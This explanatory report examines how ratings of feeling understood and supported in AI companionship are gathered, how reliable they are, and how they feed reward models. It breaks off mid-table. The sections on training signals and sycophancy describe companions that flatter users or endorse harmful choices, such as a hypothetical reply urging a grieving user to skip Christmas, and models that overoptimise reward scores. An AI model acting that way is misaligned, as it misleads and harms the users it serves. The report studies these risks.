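# Human ratings of relational quality in AI companionship, and the risks of optimising for them

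## AI companions, relational quality and ratings used as a training signal

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for this. Their users talk with a named character and may keep up a friendship or romance with it for months. Far more people use a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT, and they might ask it to draft an email and then tell it about a quarrel at home. Nearly all these systems now run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation.

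A conversation with an AI companion about a quarrel at home can't be scored against a correct answer. Researchers and companies therefore mostly judge it by asking the user how understood or supported they felt, or by asking someone else to read the transcript and rate it. Developers can also use these ratings to train the next version of the system, which changes its behaviour in whatever way raises the ratings.

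### Who uses AI companions

How a chatbot is marketed is a poor guide to whether people use it as a companion. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, uses "AI companionship" to cover personal advice, emotional support and role-play with any chatbot, but studies only apps marketed for companionship. That is sensible for an audit of apps, but it would leave out most people who use AI this way. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and found that some confided in ChatGPT while others used Replika as a writing assistant. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a reanalysis of survey answers from 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 19.7% a dedicated app. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional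 Dependence* (2026) suggests that this is because emotional support often arises as a by-product of some other task. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter, for example, may end up talking about the redundancy that made them need it.

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on how the question is worded. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They found that 33% had, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who reported such use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used products designed for companionship. Respondents could select more than one product, according to the AI Security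 Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the same survey. The respondents had signed up for a trial that involved talking to an AI for a month, which may have attracted people already at ease with chatbots.

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults a narrower question in December 2025 and got a lower figure: 20.2% had ever used an AI companion, with Replika and Character AI given as examples. Of those, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and 7.6% used one daily, or about 1.5% of the sample. Among people who used any chatbot at least weekly, 31% turned to it for personal and emotional support, or roughly 21% of all respondents. That 21% is probably too high for the UK as a whole, because the respondents came from an online panel on which 92.7% had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC,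 which Enock and Margetts cite, found that 58% of the UK public had used one and 35% used one weekly. If weekly users in the Ipsos study seek emotional support at the same rate as those on the panel, about 11% of UK adults regularly use chatbots and seek emotional support from them.

The American figure is similar. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of 5,119 US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". That figure is higher mostly because using a chatbot for entertainment was enough to qualify, and 66% of the group had done so. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and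 2% of internet-using adults. The 5% who turned to AI when lonely is close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

Figures for teenagers vary in the same way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 young Americans in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, but only a third used one for any kind of social interaction. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) states that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

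Estimates based on conversations are smaller still. Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, estimated that 2.9% of conversations with it are "affective", a figure that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites alongside the surveys. This is consistent with the surveys because they count people, not conversations. Someone who opens an assistant 33 times for work and once for comfort counts in a survey as a person who uses AI for comfort, though only 2.9% of their conversations are about comfort.

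### What relational quality consists of

Relational quality is how good a relationship or an exchange is for the person in it. Part of this is how it feels at the time, and psychologists who study friends and couples have a well-developed account of that feeling. Harry Reis, Margaret Clark and John Holmes introduced the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for a person's belief that someone else understands, validates and cares for them. Understanding means grasping what the other person thinks and feels, for instance that a man who complains about his brother's wedding is really upset about not being best man. Validating means treating his reaction as one a reasonable person could have, and caring means being concerned for his wellbeing.

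Users can perceive one of these components without the others. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked companion users about each separately, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, 43% that it understands them as a person, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. Validation may be the easiest to supply, since a system can tell someone that their anger makes sense without knowing much about them. It is harder to believe that a program cares. One respondent wrote that AI did not care about them, though it was "good at making me feel like it does". Perceived responsiveness describes how the user sees the AI, so a questionnaire can measure it whether or not the AI actually understands or cares.

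Researchers sometimes use the same label for different measures. Perceived understanding, in the strict sense, is a person's report that the other party grasps what they think and feel. Kirk and colleagues use the term for a measure that combines feeling understood, feeling connected, and sensing that the AI was aware of one's thoughts and feelings. Connection is surely related to understanding, but a person can feel close to somebody who has misread them.

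Support differs from responsiveness because it concerns what one party provides. Emotional support is comfort and sympathy, esteem support is reassurance that people are capable or worth something, and informational support is facts, advice or a better way of looking at the problem. Suppose a user has just failed a driving test for the third time. "That must be crushing after all that practice" is emotional support; "you stayed calm in traffic that would have rattled you a year ago" is esteem support; "look at the fault sheet and book two lessons on whatever it lists" is informational support. The best kind depends on what the person needs. A user who describes a new lump and wonders whether to see a doctor may find a soothing reply very pleasant, but it would be bad support.

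How an exchange feels can differ from its later effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to a version of the AI made warmer and more personal left their conversations in a slightly better mood than people with a colder version, by about 2.5 percentage points. After four weeks, there was no discernible difference between the groups in emotional or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an experiment on loneliness with a similar result, in which relief persisted across a week of daily use but did not accumulate from one session to the next. Conversely, people seldom enjoy being told by a friend that they drink too much, but they are sometimes grateful for it a year later.

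A conversation with a companion raises three separate questions: whether the user felt understood, whether the companion supported them well, and whether they rated the conversation highly. A user might feel understood by a reply that gives harmful advice, or rate a chat highly because it was funny, even though it offered neither understanding nor support.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

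A language model fresh from its first training can continue any text, and it has no particular tendency to be kind or useful. Developers instil that afterwards, largely with human judgements. In the commonest arrangement a person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. That person may be the user or a paid rater who reads the conversation from outside, and the difference matters for companions, since the paid rater can only guess whether the user felt understood. A cheaper source is the thumbs-up button beneath a reply. (Scales and questionnaires are also possible.)

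Human judgements are too slow and costly to collect for every reply that a model produces in training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in the conversation and a candidate reply and gives out a single number r, the reward. For comparisons between two replies A and B, the usual link between the numbers and the choice is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

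P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a much higher reward for A gives a probability near 1.

For example, a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday. I clearly don't matter to her." Reply A says that this is hurtful and that the user deserves better from her. Reply B also says that it is hurtful, and asks whether the sister has had a hard month. If the reward model currently gives A a reward of 1.4 and B a reward of 0.6, the difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. If the rater chooses A, training raises r(A) and lowers r(B) in proportion to the shortfall, 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the rater chooses B, training lowers r(A) and raises r(B) in proportion to 0.69,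 more than twice as much, because the prediction was further off. Over many thousands of comparisons, the rewards settle where the predicted choices fit the real ones as closely as the model allows.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 69%. A reward of 1.4 therefore means only that raters would tend to prefer that reply to one with a reward of 0.6, and both replies might be poor. The formula also does not represent why raters' choices are split. A prediction of 69% fits a population in which 69% of people firmly want reply A and the rest firmly want B, but also one in which everyone wavers, choosing A 69% of the time. A companion trained on this single number will lean towards A with everyone, unless the conversation shows which reply the user would prefer.

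In the last step, the companion produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the companion to make high-scoring replies more likely. With enough of this training, the predicted score can keep rising after the conversations have stopped improving, a failure known as overoptimisation. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the companion directly on the comparisons, using the same formula.

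This procedure doesn't record whether the user called her sister or how that went. Kirk and colleagues point out more generally that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, though people then use the systems for months. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) suggest that fitting models to human preferences may itself encourage users to become strongly attached to them. They studied some 30,000 conversations that users of companion apps posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and found that the chatbots closely mirrored users' emotions. They did not compare these chatbots with models trained some other way, so the suggestion about training remains a conjecture.

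### Reliability, validity and sycophancy

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. If two people read the same chat about a bereavement and one scores the companion's empathy at 85 out of 100 while the other scores it at 30, the rating is unreliable. Validity is how well a rating measures what its designers intend. If users mark a companion as "supportive" whenever it uses their name and compliments them, regardless of its advice about their debts, the rating is a poor measure of support.

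The ratings in the debt example could be perfectly reliable, with every user responding to the compliments in the same way every time. But reliability does limit how well a rating can measure anything. In classical test theory, the standard mathematics of questionnaires, a rating cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. If two rounds of the same rating correlate at 0.49, the rating's correlation with the user's wellbeing a month later can be at most 0.7, and may be zero.

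Low validity is a worse problem for training than low reliability. Unreliable judgements are noisy, but a developer can average out the noise by collecting more judgements, provided the errors are independent. If the judgements are invalid, more data only teaches the reward model the wrong thing more precisely, and agreement among the raters will look like a sign of quality.

A companion trained on these ratings might learn to be sycophantic, affirming a user's views, actions or self-image whether or not this is warranted. For example, if a man says that he sent his ex-girlfriend forty messages last night, a sycophantic companion might reply that this shows how deeply he loves. Sycophancy is easy to mistake for validation, but a companion can validate his feelings without approving of what he did. It could say that missing her so badly is understandable and still tell him to stop writing.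 Both replies would probably leave him feeling understood, so a rating of how understood he felt might not distinguish them. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, but users who do not notice sycophancy have no reason to mark a reply down for it.

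## How ratings of understanding and support are collected

What a rating can show about a companion depends on who gives it and when. The user can give a rating every second, after every reply, at the end of the chat or once a week, and a stranger can rate the same chat from a recording. Frequent ratings show which moments mattered but disrupt the conversation. Less frequent ratings avoid this, but the user has to rely on memory.

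### Two meanings of "continuous"

Researchers use "continuous" to describe two unrelated features of a rating, its scale and its timing. On a continuous scale, the rater marks a point on an unbroken line, usually from 0 to 100, instead of choosing from, for example, five or seven boxes. A moment-by-moment rating is continuous in its timing, because the rater keeps updating the answer during the conversation.

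A study can use an unbroken scale without collecting ratings continuously, or the reverse. Efthimiou, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads*, had pairs of strangers talk for five minutes and then rate the conversation once. Each person marked its ease, enjoyment, success, friendliness and awkwardness on unbroken 100-point lines. The researchers reversed the awkwardness score and added the five scores together to measure rapport. Atkins, Uskul and Cooper (2016), in *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain*, had viewers adjust their rating throughout a video, but on a nine-point scale.

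A dial can be used to collect single ratings as well as continuous ones. In *Listening to a Consonant Chord Progression during Live Face-to-Face Gaze*, people gazed at each other in silence, then used a dial once after each run to answer "How connected do you feel to your partner?" in whole numbers from 0 to 5.

*Measuring the experience of social connection within specific social interactions* includes a questionnaire called the Positivity Resonance Scale. After a conversation, people use a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the percentage of the time that, for instance, thoughts and feelings flowed easily. Their answers show roughly how much of the conversation went well, but not which parts.

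### Dials, sliders and replays

In the finest-grained method, the rater moves a dial, slider or joystick while a computer records its position at short intervals. In the experiments by Atkins and colleagues, British and East Asian students watched videos and turned a dial between "very negative" and "very positive" to show their own feelings. The dial started at the midpoint and the computer recorded its position every half-second, taking 15 readings in the seven seconds after a needle touched a hand on screen. In longer videos, people described bullying or a break-up. The students' feelings varied widely during these, and an average would have hidden most of this variation, so the researchers counted how often each student turned the dial up, turned it down or left it alone.

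These students only had to watch. Someone typing to a companion would have to take a hand off the keyboard to move a dial, and would have to judge the conversation while having it. A spoken conversation leaves the hands free but still divides the user's attention. If the dial doesn't move, the user's feelings may be steady, or the user may have forgotten about the dial.

To avoid interrupting the conversation, users can rate it afterwards by watching a recording and moving a slider to show how each moment felt. This takes as long as the conversation did, and users now know how it ended, which can affect their ratings. If a blunt question from the companion stung at the time but led to something kind two minutes later, the user will probably rate it more generously on the replay.

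Outsiders can rate a recording in the same way. In *Sound is essential for observers to accurately assess unsuccessful conversations*, observers moved a slider between "unsuccessful" and "successful" throughout a video of two people talking. Afterwards they gave an overall score on the same five-point scale that the speakers had used, so the two sets of scores can be compared directly.

Researchers can reduce the amount of rating by choosing a few moments and having outsiders rate only those. For *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, raters watched 100 clips that each contained a silence of more than two seconds, and answered questions such as "How connected did the two people seem during the gap?" Half the clips showed friends and half showed strangers, but the raters did not know which. This matters because long silences had weakened the feeling of connection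 between strangers and strengthened it between friends. Outsiders reading a companion's chat log have a similar difficulty, because a curt reply may be part of a private joke from weeks earlier.

### Measuring whether one person reads another correctly

Psychologists also use replays to measure empathic accuracy, which is how well one person can tell what another is feeling. The procedure in Devlin, Zaki and colleagues (2014), *Not As Good as You Think?*, begins with speakers who talk on camera about emotional events in their lives, such as the death of a parent or a dispute with a landlord. Each speaker then watches the video and continuously rates how he or she felt while talking, from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Later, a viewer watches the same video and continuously rates how the speaker seems to feel. The researchers average both sets of ratings over two-second periods,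 so that a video of 102 seconds gives 51 pairs of numbers, and correlate them:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

Here xₜ is the speaker's average rating in period t, yₜ is the viewer's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the whole video. A result of 1 means the viewer's ratings rose and fell exactly in step with the speaker's, and 0 means the two sets of ratings had no linear relationship.

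Suppose a speaker rates his own happiness over four periods as 5, 4, 2 and 3. Two observers also rate his happiness. Ana gives 7, 6, 4 and 5, and Ben gives 5, 5, 3 and 2. Ana's ratings have a correlation of 1 with the speaker's, although she always rates him two points too high. Ben's ratings are never more than one point out, but their correlation is 0.77 because he misses the first fall and mistakes the final rise for another fall.

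Atkins and colleagues used a coarser measure that would reverse this ranking. Their speakers and viewers filled in the same checklist of emotions after the event. The researchers averaged the absolute differences between their ratings and made the result negative, so that higher scores meant greater accuracy. On this measure, Ana would score −2 and Ben −0.75. The correlation measures how well a listener notices changes of mood, while the difference score measures how accurately they judge how bad things are, and a companion could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

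Both methods measure the listener's accuracy, which can differ from how well understood the speaker feels. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and feeling understood. Nineteen American adults used an emotional-support agent for 14 days, and in each session they described something that had happened to them. The agent estimated how pleasant, how aroused and how much in control they felt, and they rated the same things without seeing its estimates. For pleasantness, the estimates correlated with users' own ratings at 0.68 and were off by 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.24. Users also rated how well the agent had understood them, and these ratings had little relation to the size of its errors.

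Users seem to have based their judgement on the conversation itself. Fourteen of the 19 said they valued clarifying questions and follow-ups, which let them correct the agent before it offered advice. The sample is small, but the 1,093 sessions suggest that a developer can't use the accuracy of mood detection to determine whether users feel understood.

Listeners' opinions of their own empathy are no substitute either. In the study by Devlin and colleagues, people who generally felt more positive emotion described themselves as more empathic, but they were less accurate about the speaker in the most distressing video. Psychotherapy research also supports asking the person receiving the empathy. Nyman, Noromies and colleagues (2025) note in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* that the empathy clients perceive predicts how well therapy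 works, with a medium-sized effect, whereas ratings by observers or by therapists themselves have not been shown to predict this.

A brief search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study in which users rated, moment by moment, how understood they felt in a conversation with an AI system. In the closest existing work, users rate one reply at a time. The moment-by-moment method would need little adaptation. A user could watch a screen recording of the chat and move a slider labelled "how understood did you feel?", and an outsider could use a second slider to guess the user's ratings.

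### Rating single replies

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers and other "information workers" held 695 conversations with language models and rated the empathy of each reply and of the whole conversation. The rating scheme divides empathy into seven behaviours that users can observe, so they do not have to decide whether the system feels anything. The behaviours are recognising the user's feelings, grasping the reasons for them, responding fittingly, expressing a wish to help, showing interest, remembering what the user said earlier, and taking account of the user's circumstances.

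Ratings of single replies can show which reply was a mistake. Suh and colleagues found that users rated conversations with even one poor reply much lower overall, which a final score alone could not have revealed. But collecting these ratings interrupts the user after every message, and a user who must keep grading a companion may begin to talk to it as an examiner would. A single score also can't distinguish the good and bad parts of a reply. If a long message opens with a wrong guess about the user's marriage and closes with a very good question, the user has to give one score for both.

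A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button interrupts much less, because the user can ignore it. It records a yes or no about one reply, but not the reason. A user who doesn't press it may have thought the reply was acceptable, disliked it mildly or never noticed the button. Users probably press it more often when they are delighted or annoyed, so the clicks may misrepresent even the overall experience of the users who made them.

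Users can also compare replies. Before their month-long trial of warmer and colder versions of an AI, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study with 297 people to check that they could control how far the AI tried to build a relationship. Participants read one prompt with four replies and ranked the replies from most to least relationship-seeking. They also chatted with four versions at once and ranked them by relationship-seeking and by preference. Comparing replies is often easier than scoring each one, but a ranking does not show whether even the best reply is good. The pairwise choices used to train a reward model have the same limitation.

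### Rating a session or a week

In most studies, people give their ratings after the conversation ends. This avoids interrupting the conversation, but it reduces the whole exchange to one answer, and the last few messages may influence that answer too much.

Ratings can take up a good part of a short session. In the trial by Quan and colleagues, users rated their pleasantness, arousal and sense of control before and after each conversation. They then rated its helpfulness and warmth, the feasibility of the advice and their willingness to act on it, and finally how well the agent had understood them, on a scale from 1 to 7. That makes 11 ratings for a session that typically lasted under three minutes. Users who gave a score of 4 or below for understanding were also asked to correct the agent. Users may have learned that a 5 let them finish sooner, which would inflate the average understanding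 score of 5.45, but the study did not test this.

Users who felt better understood also reported a larger improvement in mood, but the correlation was only 0.13, so the researchers would have learned very little about whether users felt understood from mood ratings alone.

A weekly questionnaire is less of a burden and suits questions about the relationship, such as whether the user misses the companion between chats, but it can't show which conversation produced the answer. A user who had four dull chats and then a wonderful one shortly before answering may give the same score as someone who had five good ones.

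Researchers can also ask the same question twice, right after a conversation and again once the feeling has had time to fade. *Drug-induced social connection* reports an experiment in which pairs of people talked after taking MDMA or methamphetamine, then rated their closeness to their partner at the end of the session and again a week later. A rating that stays high after a week is better evidence of a bond than one given while the drug, or the charm of a new companion, is still influencing the rater.

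### Questionnaires for partners, therapists and machines

To measure whether users feel understood, researchers usually adapt a questionnaire designed for rating people. The Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale comes from research on couples, and its standard version has 12 statements about the other person, such as "understands me" and "sees the 'real' me". *How to Improve Others' Emotions* (Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis, 2023) used nine adapted statements, including "The other participant was responsive to my needs", for students who had just met and talked for six minutes about something stressful. A study of first conversations with a companion would need similar changes, because few people can judge after six minutes whether someone sees the "real" them. The nine statements covered understanding, validation and caring, and the researchers combined them into one score, so a companion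 that validates everything could score the same as one that rarely flatters but understands the user much better.

The Connection During Conversations Scale is broader, with 16 statements covering a sense of having something in common, the partner's responsiveness, the interest each person takes, and how pleasant the conversation feels. In this scale, responsiveness is one part of connection, whereas Kirk and colleagues count connection as one part of understanding.

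The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale uses pictures instead of statements. People pick from seven pairs of circles, ranging from entirely separate to almost completely overlapping, the pair that best represents them and the other person. The scale takes a few seconds and can be used for a friend, a stranger or a chatbot, but it measures only closeness.

Other questionnaires come from psychotherapy. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published his Relationship Inventory in 1962 to test Carl Rogers's theory that clients improve when the therapist is understanding, accepting and genuine. Clients rate statements about the therapist from −3 to +3, with no neutral option. One statement on empathy is that the therapist realises what the client means even when the client has trouble saying it. This is a stricter test than whether the therapist seems kind, and it would work well for rating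 an AI companion.

Working-alliance scales measure the emotional bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. A client might rate whether the therapist likes them and whether the two agree on what the client needs to work on. Questions about what to work on are harder to apply to a companion, since many users have no goal beyond someone to talk to. High scores may also be less informative outside in-person therapy. According to Nyman and colleagues, clients in guided internet treatment rate the alliance as highly as clients who meet their therapist in person, but these ratings seldom predict whether the treatment works.

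Patients use the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure to rate a doctor on ten items, including "Really listening", "Fully understanding your concerns" and "Making a plan of action with you". They score each item from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent"), for a total between 10 and 50. Nyman and colleagues gave the measure to 75 students after a short online interview about their wellbeing, conducted either by a live interviewer or through recorded clips that the students believed were live. The students could also mark an item "not applicable", and they did so 128 times. Ninety-nine of these responses were to the plan of action item and "Helping you take control", and they made up about two-thirds of all responses to those two items. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates and warn that readers should treat the two items with caution. People rating an AI companion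 after an ordinary chat about their day would probably mark the same items "not applicable".

Researchers have also written scales for rating machines. *Watching AI Think* (2026) lists ten statements from the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale. Six concern emotional responsiveness, for example "The chatbot considered my mental state", and four concern understanding and trust, for example "The chatbot understood my goals". Understanding someone's goals is useful, but it is different from understanding their grief. The scale also includes the statement "The chatbot expressed emotions", so a system can raise its score by claiming to be sad, which might comfort some users and put others off.

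The titles of scales can also mislead. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a scale called State Empathy Towards AI, which measures how much empathy the user feels for the chatbot. A user who pities a lonely-sounding chatbot could score high on it and still feel misunderstood.

### A month of ratings in full

The trial by Kirk and colleagues combined several of these procedures. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their own emotional lives or British politics. After each conversation they marked three lines from 0 to 100, running from "dislike" to "like", "boring" to "engaging", and "unhelpful" to "helpful". Nearly 2,000 people gave 37,556 ratings on each line, or about 19 per person. Those who discussed emotional topics also marked their mood before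 and after each conversation on an affect grid, a square with one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from sleepy to alert.

On Fridays, participants rated seven more statements on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). The researchers analysed two of the statements individually and combined the other five into two measures.

| Friday statement | What it was meant to capture | Measure used in the analysis |
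|---|---|---|
| "I felt connected to the AI during our conversations" | Connection | Perceived understanding |
| "I felt the AI is aware of what I am thinking or feeling" | Responsiveness | Perceived understanding |
| "I felt that the AI really understands me" | Understanding | Perceived understanding |
| "I wish I could talk to the AI about problems or decisions" between sessions | Cognitive reliance | Reliance |
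| "I have used information that the AI told me or acted on its advice" | Behavioural reliance | Reliance |
| "I felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with this AI" | Self-disclosure | Self-disclosure |
| "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | Separation distress | Separation distress |

When the researchers pooled the statements, they kept every answer as a separate observation instead of averaging each person's answers. A participant who answered every Friday therefore contributed 12 observations to perceived understanding, and the statistical model accounted for which statement each answer came from. They pooled these statements because people tended to answer them similarly, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.79. A user's answers can still differ from one statement to another. Suppose one user gives 80 for connection, 40 for awareness and 45 for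 understanding, while another gives 45, 75 and 45. Both average 55, but the first feels close to an AI he finds not very perceptive, while the second finds the AI perceptive but doesn't feel especially close to it.

Some of the statements are narrower or broader than their labels. The one for responsiveness covers the AI's awareness of the user's thoughts and feelings, but not validation or care. The one for self-disclosure measures comfort, so a user could agree strongly without having revealed anything. The statement about using the AI's information or advice doesn't distinguish major decisions, such as leaving a husband, from minor ones, such as trying a soup recipe. The sadness statement also changes meaning in the last week, when the conversations end permanently instead of pausing until Monday.

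On Fridays participants also chose a pair of overlapping circles, rated whether they saw the AI as more like a tool or a friend, and said whether it seemed to remember their earlier conversations. The researchers measured wellbeing only twice, before and after the month. They used 23 questions from four established scales, covering depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. They then reduced the answers to two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. These questions are about the participant's life rather than the AI, so the answers can reveal a harm that the participant has not connected with the AI.

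Finally, the researchers looked for a sign of attachment that did not depend on a rating. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye did so in their own time. In the earlier study of 297 people, the researchers had also asked how much participants would pay for a month's access, from £0 to £30. Both measures indicate how much someone wants the AI, but not whether it supports them well.

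### One conversation, four records

Suppose Nadia, whose mother died in March, tells her companion that her father is bringing his new girlfriend to Christmas dinner. The companion replies that it must feel as if he is replacing her mother. Nadia says it isn't that. She likes the woman, but her father told her brother first. The companion apologises and says it must sting to hear second when she is the one who visits him every Sunday. Nadia asks what she should do. The companion says she deserves to come first for once, and that she should stay at home on Christmas Day and let him notice.

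If Nadia watched a replay and moved a slider to show how understood she felt, the slider might start at 50 and fall to 20 during the first reply. It would barely move during the apology, then jump to 90 when the companion mentioned her Sunday visits and stay there until the end. The record would show when the misunderstanding happened and which words repaired it.

If she rated each reply from 1 to 7 for understanding, she might give 2, 6 and 6. These ratings would show that the first reply went wrong and the second put it right, but not that the improvement came entirely from the part about Sundays rather than the apology.

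If she had only a thumbs-up button, she might ignore it twice and then press it for the last reply, which she enjoyed most. The only feedback recorded would be her approval of advice that could start a family quarrel.

If she rated the conversation from 0 to 100 after it ended, she might give 88 for feeling understood. She could give the same rating to a conversation in which the companion had understood the problem from the start. She might also give 85 for helpfulness, since she would be answering several weeks before Christmas.

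## Which rating schemes measure reliably

Nadia's 88 out of 100 for feeling understood could be unreliable in several ways. She might have given 60 to a similar question on the same form. A stranger who read the chat might have given 40, and Nadia might have given 65 if asked again the next morning. Researchers use a different statistic for each problem, and a rating scheme can score well on one and badly on another.

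### Internal consistency, agreement and stability

Internal consistency is how closely a person's answers to the statements in one questionnaire go together. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For statements with similar spreads, alpha depends on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄:

alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

The nine responsiveness statements that Jurkiewicz and colleagues used had an alpha of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between statements. This high alpha comes partly from the length of the questionnaire, since nine statements with an average correlation of only 0.3 would still reach 0.79. Alpha also rises when people who enjoyed a conversation agree with every statement, so we can't tell from alpha whether the questionnaire measures responsiveness or general goodwill.

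Agreement between raters is how closely different people score the same conversation. For two raters, a common measure is weighted kappa, which compares their disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. In the version with squared weights,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same conversation) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Suppose Priya and Tom rate five conversations for warmth from 1 to 5. Priya gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Tom gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Their squared differences average 0.8. If we instead pair each of Priya's scores with all five of Tom's, the average is 4, so kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.80. The correlation between their scores is 0.97 because they put the conversations in nearly the same order, but kappa is lower because Tom generally gives higher scores.

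The intraclass correlation, or ICC, works for any number of raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations on which the raters agree:

ICC = V(conversations) / (V(conversations) + V(raters) + V(error)).

V(raters) is the variation due to some raters being more generous than others, and V(error) is the remaining variation. Some versions of the ICC leave out V(raters), so they don't count differences in generosity. Others measure the reliability of a panel's average rating instead of a single rater's, and can be far higher for the same data. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is reported with it.

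Stability is how closely the same person's ratings agree on two occasions. It determines how large a change must be to deserve attention. Suppose ratings on a 0 to 100 line have a standard deviation of 20 and a retest correlation of 0.7. The typical error in one rating is then 20 × √(1 − 0.7), or about 11 points, and a single user's score would have to move by about 30 points before a researcher could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. A fall from 88 to 65 in a week could therefore be due to chance.

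Stability is also the hardest of these to measure for a companion, because the relationship may really have changed between the two ratings. One solution is to have users rate the same recorded conversation twice, a week apart. For ratings of Nadia's own feelings, stability matters more than agreement between raters, since no one else had her conversation.

### Experts, crowdworkers and a language model

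Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three kinds of third-party rater on the same 200 text conversations. In each one, somebody describes a personal difficulty and a human supporter replies. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections and rated them with the questions that belonged to that collection, 21 in all:

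- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME, designed for mental-health forums, asks whether a reply expresses warmth, explores the other person's experience and communicates an understanding of it.
- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, most of them about how a reply would make the other person feel, such as understood, accepted or cared for.
- Lend an Ear has six questions about what the supporter did, including giving unsolicited advice and turning the conversation to themselves.

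Three experts answered every question independently. All three co-wrote the paper, and one trained with another, so they may agree more than unconnected experts would. But they didn't practise the questions together first, as coders in communication research normally do, so Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound. For three of the collections, the crowdworkers' ratings came from the original studies. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its instructions included three example conversations with expert scores.

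Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between crowdworkers and the experts' median rating it was 0.33 (the paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table of results supports 0.33). Between the model and the experts' median rating it was 0.60. The medians conceal large differences between questions:

| Question | Expert with expert | Crowd with experts | Model with experts |
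|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Advice giving (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
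| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

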